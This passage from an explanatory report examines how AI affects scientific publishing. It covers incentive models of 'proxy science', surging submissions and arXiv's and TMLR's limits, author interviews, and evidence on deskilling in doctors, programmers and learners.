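dy/dt = ρ y(1 − y)(γ + κx)

The factor ρ is how fast reviewers adapt relative to authors. If both tipping points lie between 0 and 1, a community almost always ends up in either careful science, where authors explore and reviewers check the work, or proxy science, where authors write for acceptance and reviewers rely on appearances. Neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone, so a community can stay in proxy science even if everyone in it would prefer careful science.

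### A worked example

Suppose careful reviewers are 40 percentage points less likely to accept an acceptance-oriented paper than an exploratory one, and proxy reviewers are 40 points more likely to accept it. Suppose also that producing the acceptance-oriented paper instead of the exploratory one saves its author a tenth of what an acceptance is worth to them. Then α = 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and β = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. For reviewers, let γ = −0.4 and κ = 0.9. The tipping points are then y* = 0.375 and x* = 0.444.

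If 20% of authors initially write for acceptance and 20% of reviews rely on proxies, other authors would lose 0.14 by switching to these practices and other reviewers would lose 0.22, so both practices die out. If both shares start at 60%, authors would gain 0.18 by switching and reviewers would gain 0.14, so both practices take over.

Now let automation make acceptance-oriented papers cheaper, so that the saving grows from 0.1 to 0.3 and α rises to −0.1. The authors' tipping point falls to y* = 0.125. In the community that starts at 20%, authors now drift towards acceptance-oriented work while reviewers are still moving towards careful checking, and the outcome depends on who adapts faster. Liu and colleagues derive an exact boundary between the two outcomes, which gives these results:

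| Starting shares (x and y) | α = −0.3 | α = −0.1 | α above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Careful science | Careful science, unless reviewers adapt about nine times more slowly than authors | Proxy science |
| 30% | Careful science | Proxy science, unless reviewers adapt at least 1.65 times as fast as authors | Proxy science |
| 60% | Proxy science | Proxy science | Proxy science |

This fall in costs endangers the community that starts at 30% but leaves the one that starts at 20% fairly safe. Once α is above zero, careful science is no longer stable anywhere, because authors prefer acceptance-oriented work even if every reviewer is careful.

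α changes only if AI reduces the resources needed for acceptance-oriented papers and exploratory research by different amounts. The number of papers may matter more than the resources each one takes. In Liu and colleagues' own example, α starts at −0.1 and would rise only to zero even if acceptance-oriented papers took no resources to produce. If acceptance-oriented authors instead wrote twice as many papers, with each taking as many resources as before, α would rise to 0.25.

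Publication counts might not reveal the change. In the same example, the venue accepts 65% of submissions under both careful science and proxy science. If a published acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the scientific value of what the venue publishes falls by 40% under proxy science. That result depends on the assumed ratio of 0.6. If it were 1.2, proxy science would be an improvement.

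### Remedies in the model

An institution can have outside experts carefully review a random share of submissions and let those reviews decide the outcome. In the worked example, auditing more than 62.5% of papers would bring any community back to careful science. That threshold rises to 87.5% once papers become easier to produce. Few conferences could audit that many, although a community that has not gone far towards proxy science needs fewer audits.

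Paying reviewers to be careful changes their behavior first, and authors follow because work aimed at acceptance is no longer worthwhile. The payment has to exceed γ + κ, the most a reviewer can gain from using proxies, which is 0.5 in the worked example.

Temporary support can be enough if it lasts until the community has passed the boundary between the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues tested this in their own example, with both shares starting at 80%. A reward for careful reviewing had to last 43 units of model time, and after any shorter trial the community slid back into proxy science. These units don't correspond to a fixed number of months. In practice, a funder should decide when to stop support by looking at how people behave rather than by setting a date in advance.

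Audits and payments to reviewers cannot restore exploratory research once α is above zero, because they work by making review careful, which is no longer enough. The remaining option is to reward exploratory work directly once someone has independently validated it, but this is the hardest to carry out because validation is slow and expensive.

Liu and colleagues suggest several ways to build such rewards into publishing. Independent researchers could earn money or credit for reproducing or refuting a claim. A venue could also promise to publish a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result, as journals already do with Registered Reports. Liu and colleagues did not simulate either idea. Changing how funders choose proposals has some support from modelling. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino,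 Turner and Contreras Kallens found that false discoveries fell when funders drew winners at random from the proposals that met a standard of rigour.

### Cheaper checking, and other limits

Nobody has measured α, β, γ or κ for a real conference. Liu and colleagues chose their inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and they say the model cannot be used to place a real community on the map or predict when it might tip. Experimental evidence that AI reviewers reward appearance makes a positive β plausible, but most reviewers who use AI still make their own judgments.

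Careful reviewers may not favour exploratory work, either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. If careful human reviewers mark down novelty, α may have been close to zero or positive before LLMs existed. Research would then not yet have achieved careful science in the model's sense.

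AI can also make assessment cheaper. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of agents that searches the literature, questions a manuscript and produces a review in about ten minutes for about $1.20, roughly a thousandth of what FARS spent on a paper. Cheap AI-written reviews make proxy review more attractive and raise γ, but cheap AI audits make careful review less of a burden and lower γ or κ. In the worked example, if κ fell below 0.4, reviewers would prefer to check carefully even when every author was writing for acceptance, and proxy science would no longer be stable. Cheap auditing could therefore offset the harm from cheap production, at least in fields where a computer can do the auditing.

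The model also simplifies a good deal. In practice, researchers mix safe projects with risky ones, and conferences can accept only a limited number of papers. When Liu and colleagues added a limit on acceptances to their own example, better reviewing alone did not remove the incentive to write for acceptance. A community that started near careful science kept its careful reviewers, but about a quarter of its authors settled on work aimed at acceptance.

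### Are academic rewards to blame?

Some defenders of AI accept that gaming is a problem but deny that AI causes it. In July 2026 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, wrote in an editorial that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), blaming publish or perish and noting that people faked data and plagiarised long before LLMs. Zhao says universities expect master's students to write papers in their first year and publish in their second, though most would need several years to learn how, so students who turn to AI are trying to survive. Zhao argues that reforming evaluation would remove this pressure but banning AI would not, and that AI can help to catch misconduct in the meantime.

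History supports much of this. Smaldino and McElreath published their simulation six years before ChatGPT. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) cites another model, in which researchers get the best publication record by running small studies with 10% to 40% power, and half of what they publish is wrong as a result.

But the reply does not refute the third premise, which is already that careers reward accepted papers. Those rewards give researchers a motive for gaming, but the labour of writing a paper used to limit how much of it anyone could do. Zhao's own account supports this, as it describes AI turning ghostwriting from an expensive and risky service into a free tool. In the worked example, the rewards stay the same, and the fall in costs is enough to tip the community that starts at 30%.

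The model also suggests that universities which stop counting papers need to reward something better in their place. In the model, only acceptance by careful reviewers compensates exploratory researchers for their higher costs. If an acceptance in the worked example were worth less than a quarter as much, with costs unchanged, α would rise above zero and authors would abandon exploratory work. This result is partly an artefact, because the model leaves out curiosity and every other reason to do good research.

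*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiring and grant committees use past papers to predict what someone will do next. If a committee cannot tell how much of the work a machine did, the papers predict less, and the committee may end up choosing skilled users of AI over skilled researchers. A committee that notices this has a reason to stop counting papers. The article in Stuff expresses a similar hope, that AI will push universities to judge publications by their influence or innovation instead of their number.

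In a 2025 simulation by Jiang, cited by Castellacci and colleagues, AI sets off a surge of submissions. The first people to use AI gain, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior academics at less prestigious universities lose the most. Even researchers who saw this coming would have a reason to join in, because if they held back they would face the same lower acceptance rate with fewer papers to submit.

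## Measured changes in publishing, topics and journal policy

Submissions have surged, as they did in Jiang's simulation, but the causes are harder to establish than the size of the increase because researchers use AI in three different ways. Many have an LLM help with the writing. Others use AI as a research tool, for example to classify images or predict protein structures. Some let an autonomous system carry out the whole study. The argument against full automation is about the third use, but nearly all the data are about the first two.

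### More papers

arXiv is the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. It received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 20,569 for September 2024 and 9,869 for September 2016. Submissions therefore took about eight years to double and then nearly doubled again in two, which means that growth went from about 10% a year to 40%. At the old rate, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 submissions in September 2026. The month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators.

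闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in those two years, while the other categories roughly doubled. AI is a booming field, so part of the sixfold rise would have happened even if nobody had used an LLM. The field's growth is a weaker explanation for the increase in other categories. Boboris also reports that authors are each submitting more papers per month, which an influx of newcomers would not produce.

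Conferences have grown quickly too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviews at ICLR 2024. Pangram's check of ICLR 2026 covered 75,800 reviews, which would imply nearly 20,000 submissions if each paper received as many reviews as in 2024.

Submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tripled within a year, according to *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. Single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. This may be the most suggestive of all these figures, since someone who works with agents has less need of co-authors. TMLR's editors now reject about 53% of submissions without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection), up from about 6% in 2023.

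Editors complain about quality as well as numbers. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better although their arguments are weak. arXiv has received more thin papers and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. The third premise predicts this behaviour. But editors are more likely to notice AI in a bad paper than in a good one, so their impressions are a poor guide to how AI affects papers in general.

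### Help with writing

Kusumegi and colleagues studied how researchers' output changed when they began writing with LLMs. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, on the biology site bioRxiv, and on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions to identify a pattern typical of LLM writing. They then searched later abstracts for that pattern.

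An author counted as an adopter from their first paper that showed it. The team compared how adopters' monthly output changed with the output of similar authors who had not adopted, and left out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result. Adopters' output rose by:

| Site | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
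|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The team used names and institutions to guess who was writing in a second language. That group gained more, as one would expect if the LLM mainly saved people time on writing in English.

Comparing authors with their own earlier output rules out that adopters were always more productive, but not that something else changed when they started using LLMs. A researcher who has just finished a large project, for example, may turn to an LLM because they have several papers to write. The adoption date also depends on output, because the detector can only identify authors who post something, and those who post more have more chances of being flagged by mistake. Kusumegi and colleagues accept that they have not established a cause. Some effect seems likely, since the increase appeared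 with every detection method they tried and writing takes time, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

They also tested whether readers can still trust polished prose as a sign of quality. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

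One possible reason is that complexity in the second group partly measures how much of the text the model wrote, and authors who relied on it most for writing may also have taken the least care over the research. The result compares different papers, not the same author's work before and after adoption, so it does not show that anyone's work got worse. Editors can, however, no longer use complex writing as a quick sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would cancel some of the benefit to people who write in a second language.

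### AI as a research tool

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied another kind of AI over a much longer period. Their data cover 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods.

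To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. Experts labelled a sample by hand, and BERT's F1-score against their labels was 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that BERT caught. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most used older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, or neural networks for images. The study mostly leaves out AI help with writing, because someone who only used ChatGPT to tidy their English would rarely mention it in an abstract.

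Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

These ratios do not establish that AI tripled anyone's output, because Hao and colleagues counted people as AI users if they had published an AI paper, and prolific authors have more chances to do that. If AI papers were scattered at random and made up 0.75% of everyone's work, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI made no difference. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the advantage remained when the team compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. For incentives, the association may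 matter more than its cause, because a doctoral student who sees AI users get ahead has a reason to become one.

The study's best-known finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers in the same field. The team turned each paper into an embedding, as Bisht and colleagues did with hypotheses, then drew batches of each kind and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical AI batch spread 4.63% less widely. The pattern appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The 4.63% figure compares two kinds of paper, so it doesn't mean that scientists now study 4.63% fewer topics than they used to. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so their effect on science as a whole must so far be small, although it should grow as more scientists use AI.

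The availability of data explains much of the narrowing. AI papers cluster in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding make almost no difference. This mechanism is separate from the tendency of LLMs to propose similar hypotheses, and the two could add up. The result is also a problem for critics who favour augmentation, because the narrowing occurred even though people chose the topics of nearly all these papers.

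The other collective figure, a 22% fall in engagement between scientists, measures how much less often papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another, compared with papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular result without building on each other's work, and some of these papers overlap a great deal. Part of the fall may have a more innocent cause, since a chemist and a geologist who both cite a paper for its method have no reason to cite each other. The study's data fit this explanation, because work that cites an AI paper spreads over slightly more ground (3.46%) than work that cites other papers.

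LLMs may broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing and Google after Bing introduced an AI chat feature in 2023. Bing's users opened 26.3% more books and found more recent and less-cited work. Authors who adopted LLMs also cited 11.9% more books. These results do not contradict the study that found researchers concentrating on the subjects with the most data, since researchers can do that and still read more widely.

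### Papers from autonomous systems

No reliable count exists of papers that autonomous systems have produced from start to finish. The well-documented cases are those that developers announced, such as the three papers from The AI Scientist and the 166 from FARS. The methods that Kusumegi and Hao used could not find the rest. A text detector can estimate whether an LLM wrote the words, but not who chose the experiments. It may flag a paper because a researcher had an LLM write up six months of laboratory work, and miss an agent's study that a researcher rewrote by hand.

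Detector results are also unstable. NeurIPS required people to do most of the writing for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. 机器之心 reports that the detector Pangram rated 273 of the 971 submissions as 100% AI-generated. But when the organisers changed the length of text that Pangram examined at a time, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) calls it bad practice for an editor to reject a paper on a detector's result alone. A person checks every such case at Reiter's venue.

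Some papers contain better evidence that nobody checked them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, and more than ten papers on arXiv, with unfinished or apparently invented results. Many have captions with instructions to replace the numbers with real measurements before submission. One abstract reports a success rate of 100%, but the captions of the supporting tables read "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah notes that this does not prove AI was involved.

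Made-up references are another trace. The share of biomedical papers with at least one rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to 57 in 10,000 in early 2026, according to a Columbia University study cited by 机器之心. Searches like these catch carelessness, but an autonomous system that runs its experiments and checks its references would leave neither trace. As the systems improve, such counts will therefore be less useful for estimating how many of their papers are in circulation.

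### arXiv's limit

arXiv tried narrower measures first. Gault recounts that in late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science directly from authors, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established one to endorse them. In May it announced a one-year ban for people who submit unchecked LLM output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The strict standard protects innocent authors, and it also lets through anyone who takes the trouble to check the references.

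Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month, in any field, and have at most three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators have spent time on them. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objects that the amount of science entering the public record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Researchers who work with agents can get from a question to a result in days while still choosing the questions and judging the answers, and they will reach the submission limit first. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work will also reach it early, as will a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Avasthi thinks arXiv should act against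 the small group of authors causing the trouble, if Dietterich is right that there is one. Avasthi also defends posting small and unfinished results, such as a single figure or a failed experiment, because sharing them early is much of the point of a preprint.

The limit is also easy to get round because it counts only the person who submits a paper. Large collaborations will probably take turns submitting, according to telescoper (2026), a blog on astronomy and academic life. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that sells papers to researchers, can do the same, though the endorsement rule makes that somewhat harder.

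Moderators' time was already scarce before the limit, though the complaint about rationing is fair. Dietterich says good papers were waiting days or weeks while moderators dealt with bad ones, so without a limit everyone faces delays. The limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, more than most researchers write. Limiting volume also fits the incentive model of Liu and colleagues, in which the number of papers can matter more than the cost of each.

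Avasthi proposes instead to give faster treatment to papers that come with their raw data, code and records of AI use, and to have software check them. This would target the actual problem, but it needs a reliable checker, and the one Luo and colleagues tested raised too many false alarms. A temporary limit is defensible until a better checker is ready. Its weakest point is that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting it.

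### Questioning authors about their papers

TMLR's editors have gone further by asking whether authors understand what they submit. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, another was too busy, and a third missed the meeting. 机器之心 reports that in the other seven cases Shah asked about the basic problem, the notation and the claims, and then about technical details. Only one paper's author answered everything. In three cases the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. In the remaining three, all single-author papers, the author could not answer even the basic questions.

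Two of the authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-generated. Another, when describing their analysis, unknowingly gave a complete account of p-hacking. The one author who answered every question admitted to a serious error in a main result. Shah invited that author to correct the paper and resubmit.

The seven conversations show that some people submit papers they cannot explain, and that a human name on a paper does not guarantee that someone has judged the work. But seven conversations about papers that already looked bad cannot show how common such papers are among all submissions. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the exercise, so no journal could repeat it for thousands of submissions.

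Shah and colleagues have since built an automated version, greCAPTCHA. It generates questions from a paper and the author's contribution statement, and the author answers them under supervision. In a test, 31 researchers answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A score on a participant's own paper had a 90% chance of being higher than a score on an unfamiliar paper. Multiple-choice questions were nearly useless because people could look up the answers in the PDF. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

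The error rate was about 20% at best. Suppose the system fails one in five genuine authors and four in five people who don't understand their papers. If a fifth of the people interviewed don't understand their papers, half of those who fail will be genuine authors. Participants also complained that the marking was rigid, that they had to explain some work their co-authors had done, and that the test could penalise slow typists and people less fluent in English.

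According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the journal will still use greCAPTCHA on some papers before full review, starting in January 2027. Given the error rate, editors would do better to treat a failed interview as a reason to look more closely than as grounds for rejection.

In the same announcement, TMLR addresses autonomous research more directly. If someone could produce a study by giving an agent system a few generic prompts, TMLR will treat it as a class project and expect something much more ambitious. This removes the reward for low-effort papers without anyone having to detect AI use. But reviewers will have to keep up with what agents can do, and a modest finding can be worth publishing even if it was easy to get. TMLR will also require each author to explain how the paper fits their wider research plans.

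TMLR already limits submissions, and its rule closes the gap in arXiv's by counting every author. A paper uses up less of each person's allowance when it has more authors. Someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Splitting each paper equally among its authors would have allowed 18, but the editors did not want people to add names just to submit more.

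### Who pays for the checking

In *AI in scientific publishing*, a July 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holden Thorp likens what is happening in scientific publishing to Taylorism, the factory management system that made people work harder and moved knowledge and decisions from workers to managers. Publishers have to check AI-generated papers carefully to protect the scientific record, which Thorp argues creates bottlenecks and demands more human effort. In the earlier *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp listed technologies that were supposed to save money or eliminate jobs, from online courses to electronic health records, and concluded that none had done so yet.

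The experience of arXiv and TMLR supports the point about effort. A paper that takes an agent a few hours can take an editor, usually a volunteer, about three hours to investigate. That is the time needed to check by hand, and Thorp does not oppose using AI for some of the checking. Meagan Phelan, summarising Thorp's January editorial for the association that publishes *Science*, reports that the journal worked with the company DataSeer to see whether authors had followed its rule on sharing data and code. Of 2,680 papers published from 2021 to 2024, 69% had shared their data. Software can check every paper for this because the question is narrow and has a clear answer. An editor still has to spend time judging whether an author chose the right analysis or understands it.

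## Whether reliance on AI weakens researchers' skills and understanding

An editor needs skills that come from doing research in order to judge whether an author chose the right analysis. The fourth premise of the argument against full automation is that people who hand research over to AI lose those skills. This premise combines three claims that need different evidence: experts lose skills they already have, novices never acquire them, and people come to believe they understand more than they do.

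### Experienced doctors

The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. For several years, some hospitals have used AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen. Hospitals also record how often doctors find polyps, so researchers can compare the same doctors' detection rates when working without AI, before and after they get used to having it.

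A Polish study that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025 raised concern that relying on AI weakens doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the study's 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before four centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies they performed without AI. Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study did not assign patients at random, and those whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier patients.

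Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no significant difference between the first and last periods in either group.

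However, the Norwegian study was too small to settle the matter. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years. Half of its colonoscopy rooms had AI, and detection in the other half did not decline. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a problem with using AI rather than a lasting loss of skill,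 but it also suggests that a good detection rate does not guarantee good judgment.

Experts may lose some skill when they work with AI, but the evidence is mixed, and the alarming result comes from the study with the weakest design.

### Learning something new

The evidence that AI hinders learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works.

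The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes using the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise AI that writes code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. This fits the view of Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, that people build skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that studying finished work cannot replace this.

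AI may also make people give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had a GPT-5 assistant while they practised fractions or reading comprehension. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

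| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. In the improved design, everyone had to pass a short test before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The sessions also lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems came straight afterwards. Some of the effect may therefore be annoyance at losing a convenient tool,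 which would soon wear off.

Learning a skill more slowly is also different from losing it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could buy hints with points they had earned. Nearly everyone improved. People without hints gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints 1.66, and those with cheap hints 1.32, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. At the end, the cheap-hint group was as accurate as the group without hints but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle.

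Some people may even learn more with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with polyp-detecting AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed unaided, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each inspection, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during training. But with only three doctors in each group, the difference in detection may be due to the doctors' own ability rather than their training.

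### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They worried most that scientists might not notice, because AI tools encourage three illusions of understanding.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they believe they understand something in more detail than they do. Most people have this illusion about zips and flush toilets until somebody asks them to explain how these work. A scientist whose model predicts well may similarly mistake prediction for explanation. Researchers have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they believe they have considered every hypothesis worth testing but have considered only those that AI tools can test. They have an illusion of objectivity when they believe an AI tool has no point of view,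 although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but later work shows that two of these beliefs would often be wrong. Bisht and colleagues got similar hypotheses from different models, which counts against the belief in exploratory breadth. Miao and colleagues' agents followed their assigned views, which counts against the belief in objectivity. Neither team asked scientists what they believed, so neither showed that scientists have these illusions.

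People may be more aware of gaps in their understanding than the argument assumes. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and some said they had been lazy. Mathematicians also readily admitted that nobody understood the Riemann proof.

Other people are easier to mislead. Wu and colleagues used people's performance during the hint period to predict their final performance. The predictions were too high for those who had bought hints and too low for everyone else. A supervisor who judges a student by AI-assisted papers could make the same mistake. Some of the authors Nihar Shah interviewed for TMLR could not explain papers they had submitted.

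### From programmers and doctors to scientists

There is much less evidence on researchers themselves, and Shah's interviews cannot show whether AI weakened the authors' skills or whether they never had them. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people than experiments do, but they rarely show what people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI.

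The programming result applies most directly to research, because many researchers who work with data have to learn unfamiliar software as they go, and checking an analysis involves finding faults in code. Fractions and logic puzzles are less like research, and the volunteers had little reason to care whether they learned anything. Doctoral students have a good reason to learn because they have to defend a thesis, but those who need papers to get a job also have a reason to take shortcuts.

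The colonoscopy studies have different strengths, because they followed doctors at work for months and the experienced doctors had performed many hundreds of colonoscopies. But the AI left most of the work to the doctors, who still had to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide what to do about each polyp. An autonomous research system would take away nearly all of researchers' practice. The Norwegian result therefore offers little reassurance about full automation. The Polish result, if right, is more worrying than it looks, because those doctors seem to have lost skill even though they kept practising.

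None of these studies tested the hardest parts of scientific judgment, such as choosing a question or deciding when to abandon a hypothesis. Researchers may wait years to find out whether they chose well, so they would probably take longer than programmers to notice that their skills were declining.

Students also learn much of this by working alongside experienced researchers, often on routine tasks that are easy to automate. In Ide's 2025 economic model, firms that automate entry-level work can reduce long-term growth because novices no longer pick up experts' tacit knowledge on the job. Similarly, a laboratory that gives its routine analyses to agents could save money now but have fewer people able to lead projects in twenty years.

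### How a community can lose knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how relying on AI can make sense for each person and still leave the community knowing less.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work hard on their own case also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they get no reward for that. When AI offers good advice on individual cases, people sensibly put in less effort and make better decisions, but they also add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. As general knowledge declines, people put even less effort into their own cases, because knowing the symptoms is no use to someone who does not understand the disease.

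Let X be the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their case, and e their effort. Precision is the inverse of variance. The function G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, turns precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful. Each person chooses e to maximise

Δ × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α, where Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

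Δ is the extra value of getting both estimates right, Y₀ is what the person knows at the outset, λe is what effort adds, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. The cost of effort is e^α/α. Because G flattens out as precision rises, better advice reduces what a person gains from effort. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + b eₜ) + Σ²

where b measures how much the community learns from each person's effort, and Σ² how fast the world changes.

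The outcome depends heavily on α, which determines how strongly people respond to incentives. If the return on effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about 1/(α − 1)%. The analysis implies that general knowledge can vanish only if α is below 1.25, where a 1% drop in the return reduces effort by more than 4%.

For example, suppose that Σ² is 0.1, that one person's effort adds very little to Y, and that without AI the community settles at a level where 80% of general estimates are useful. If AI reduces the return on effort at every level of general knowledge, the long-run share of useful estimates becomes:

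| Reduction in the return on effort | Weak response (α = 2) | Strong response (α = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 79% | 0% |

With the strong response, the share of useful estimates falls to zero if it ever drops below 27%, even before AI arrives. A 5% lower return raises this tipping point to 39%, and with a 10% lower return the share falls to zero from any starting level.

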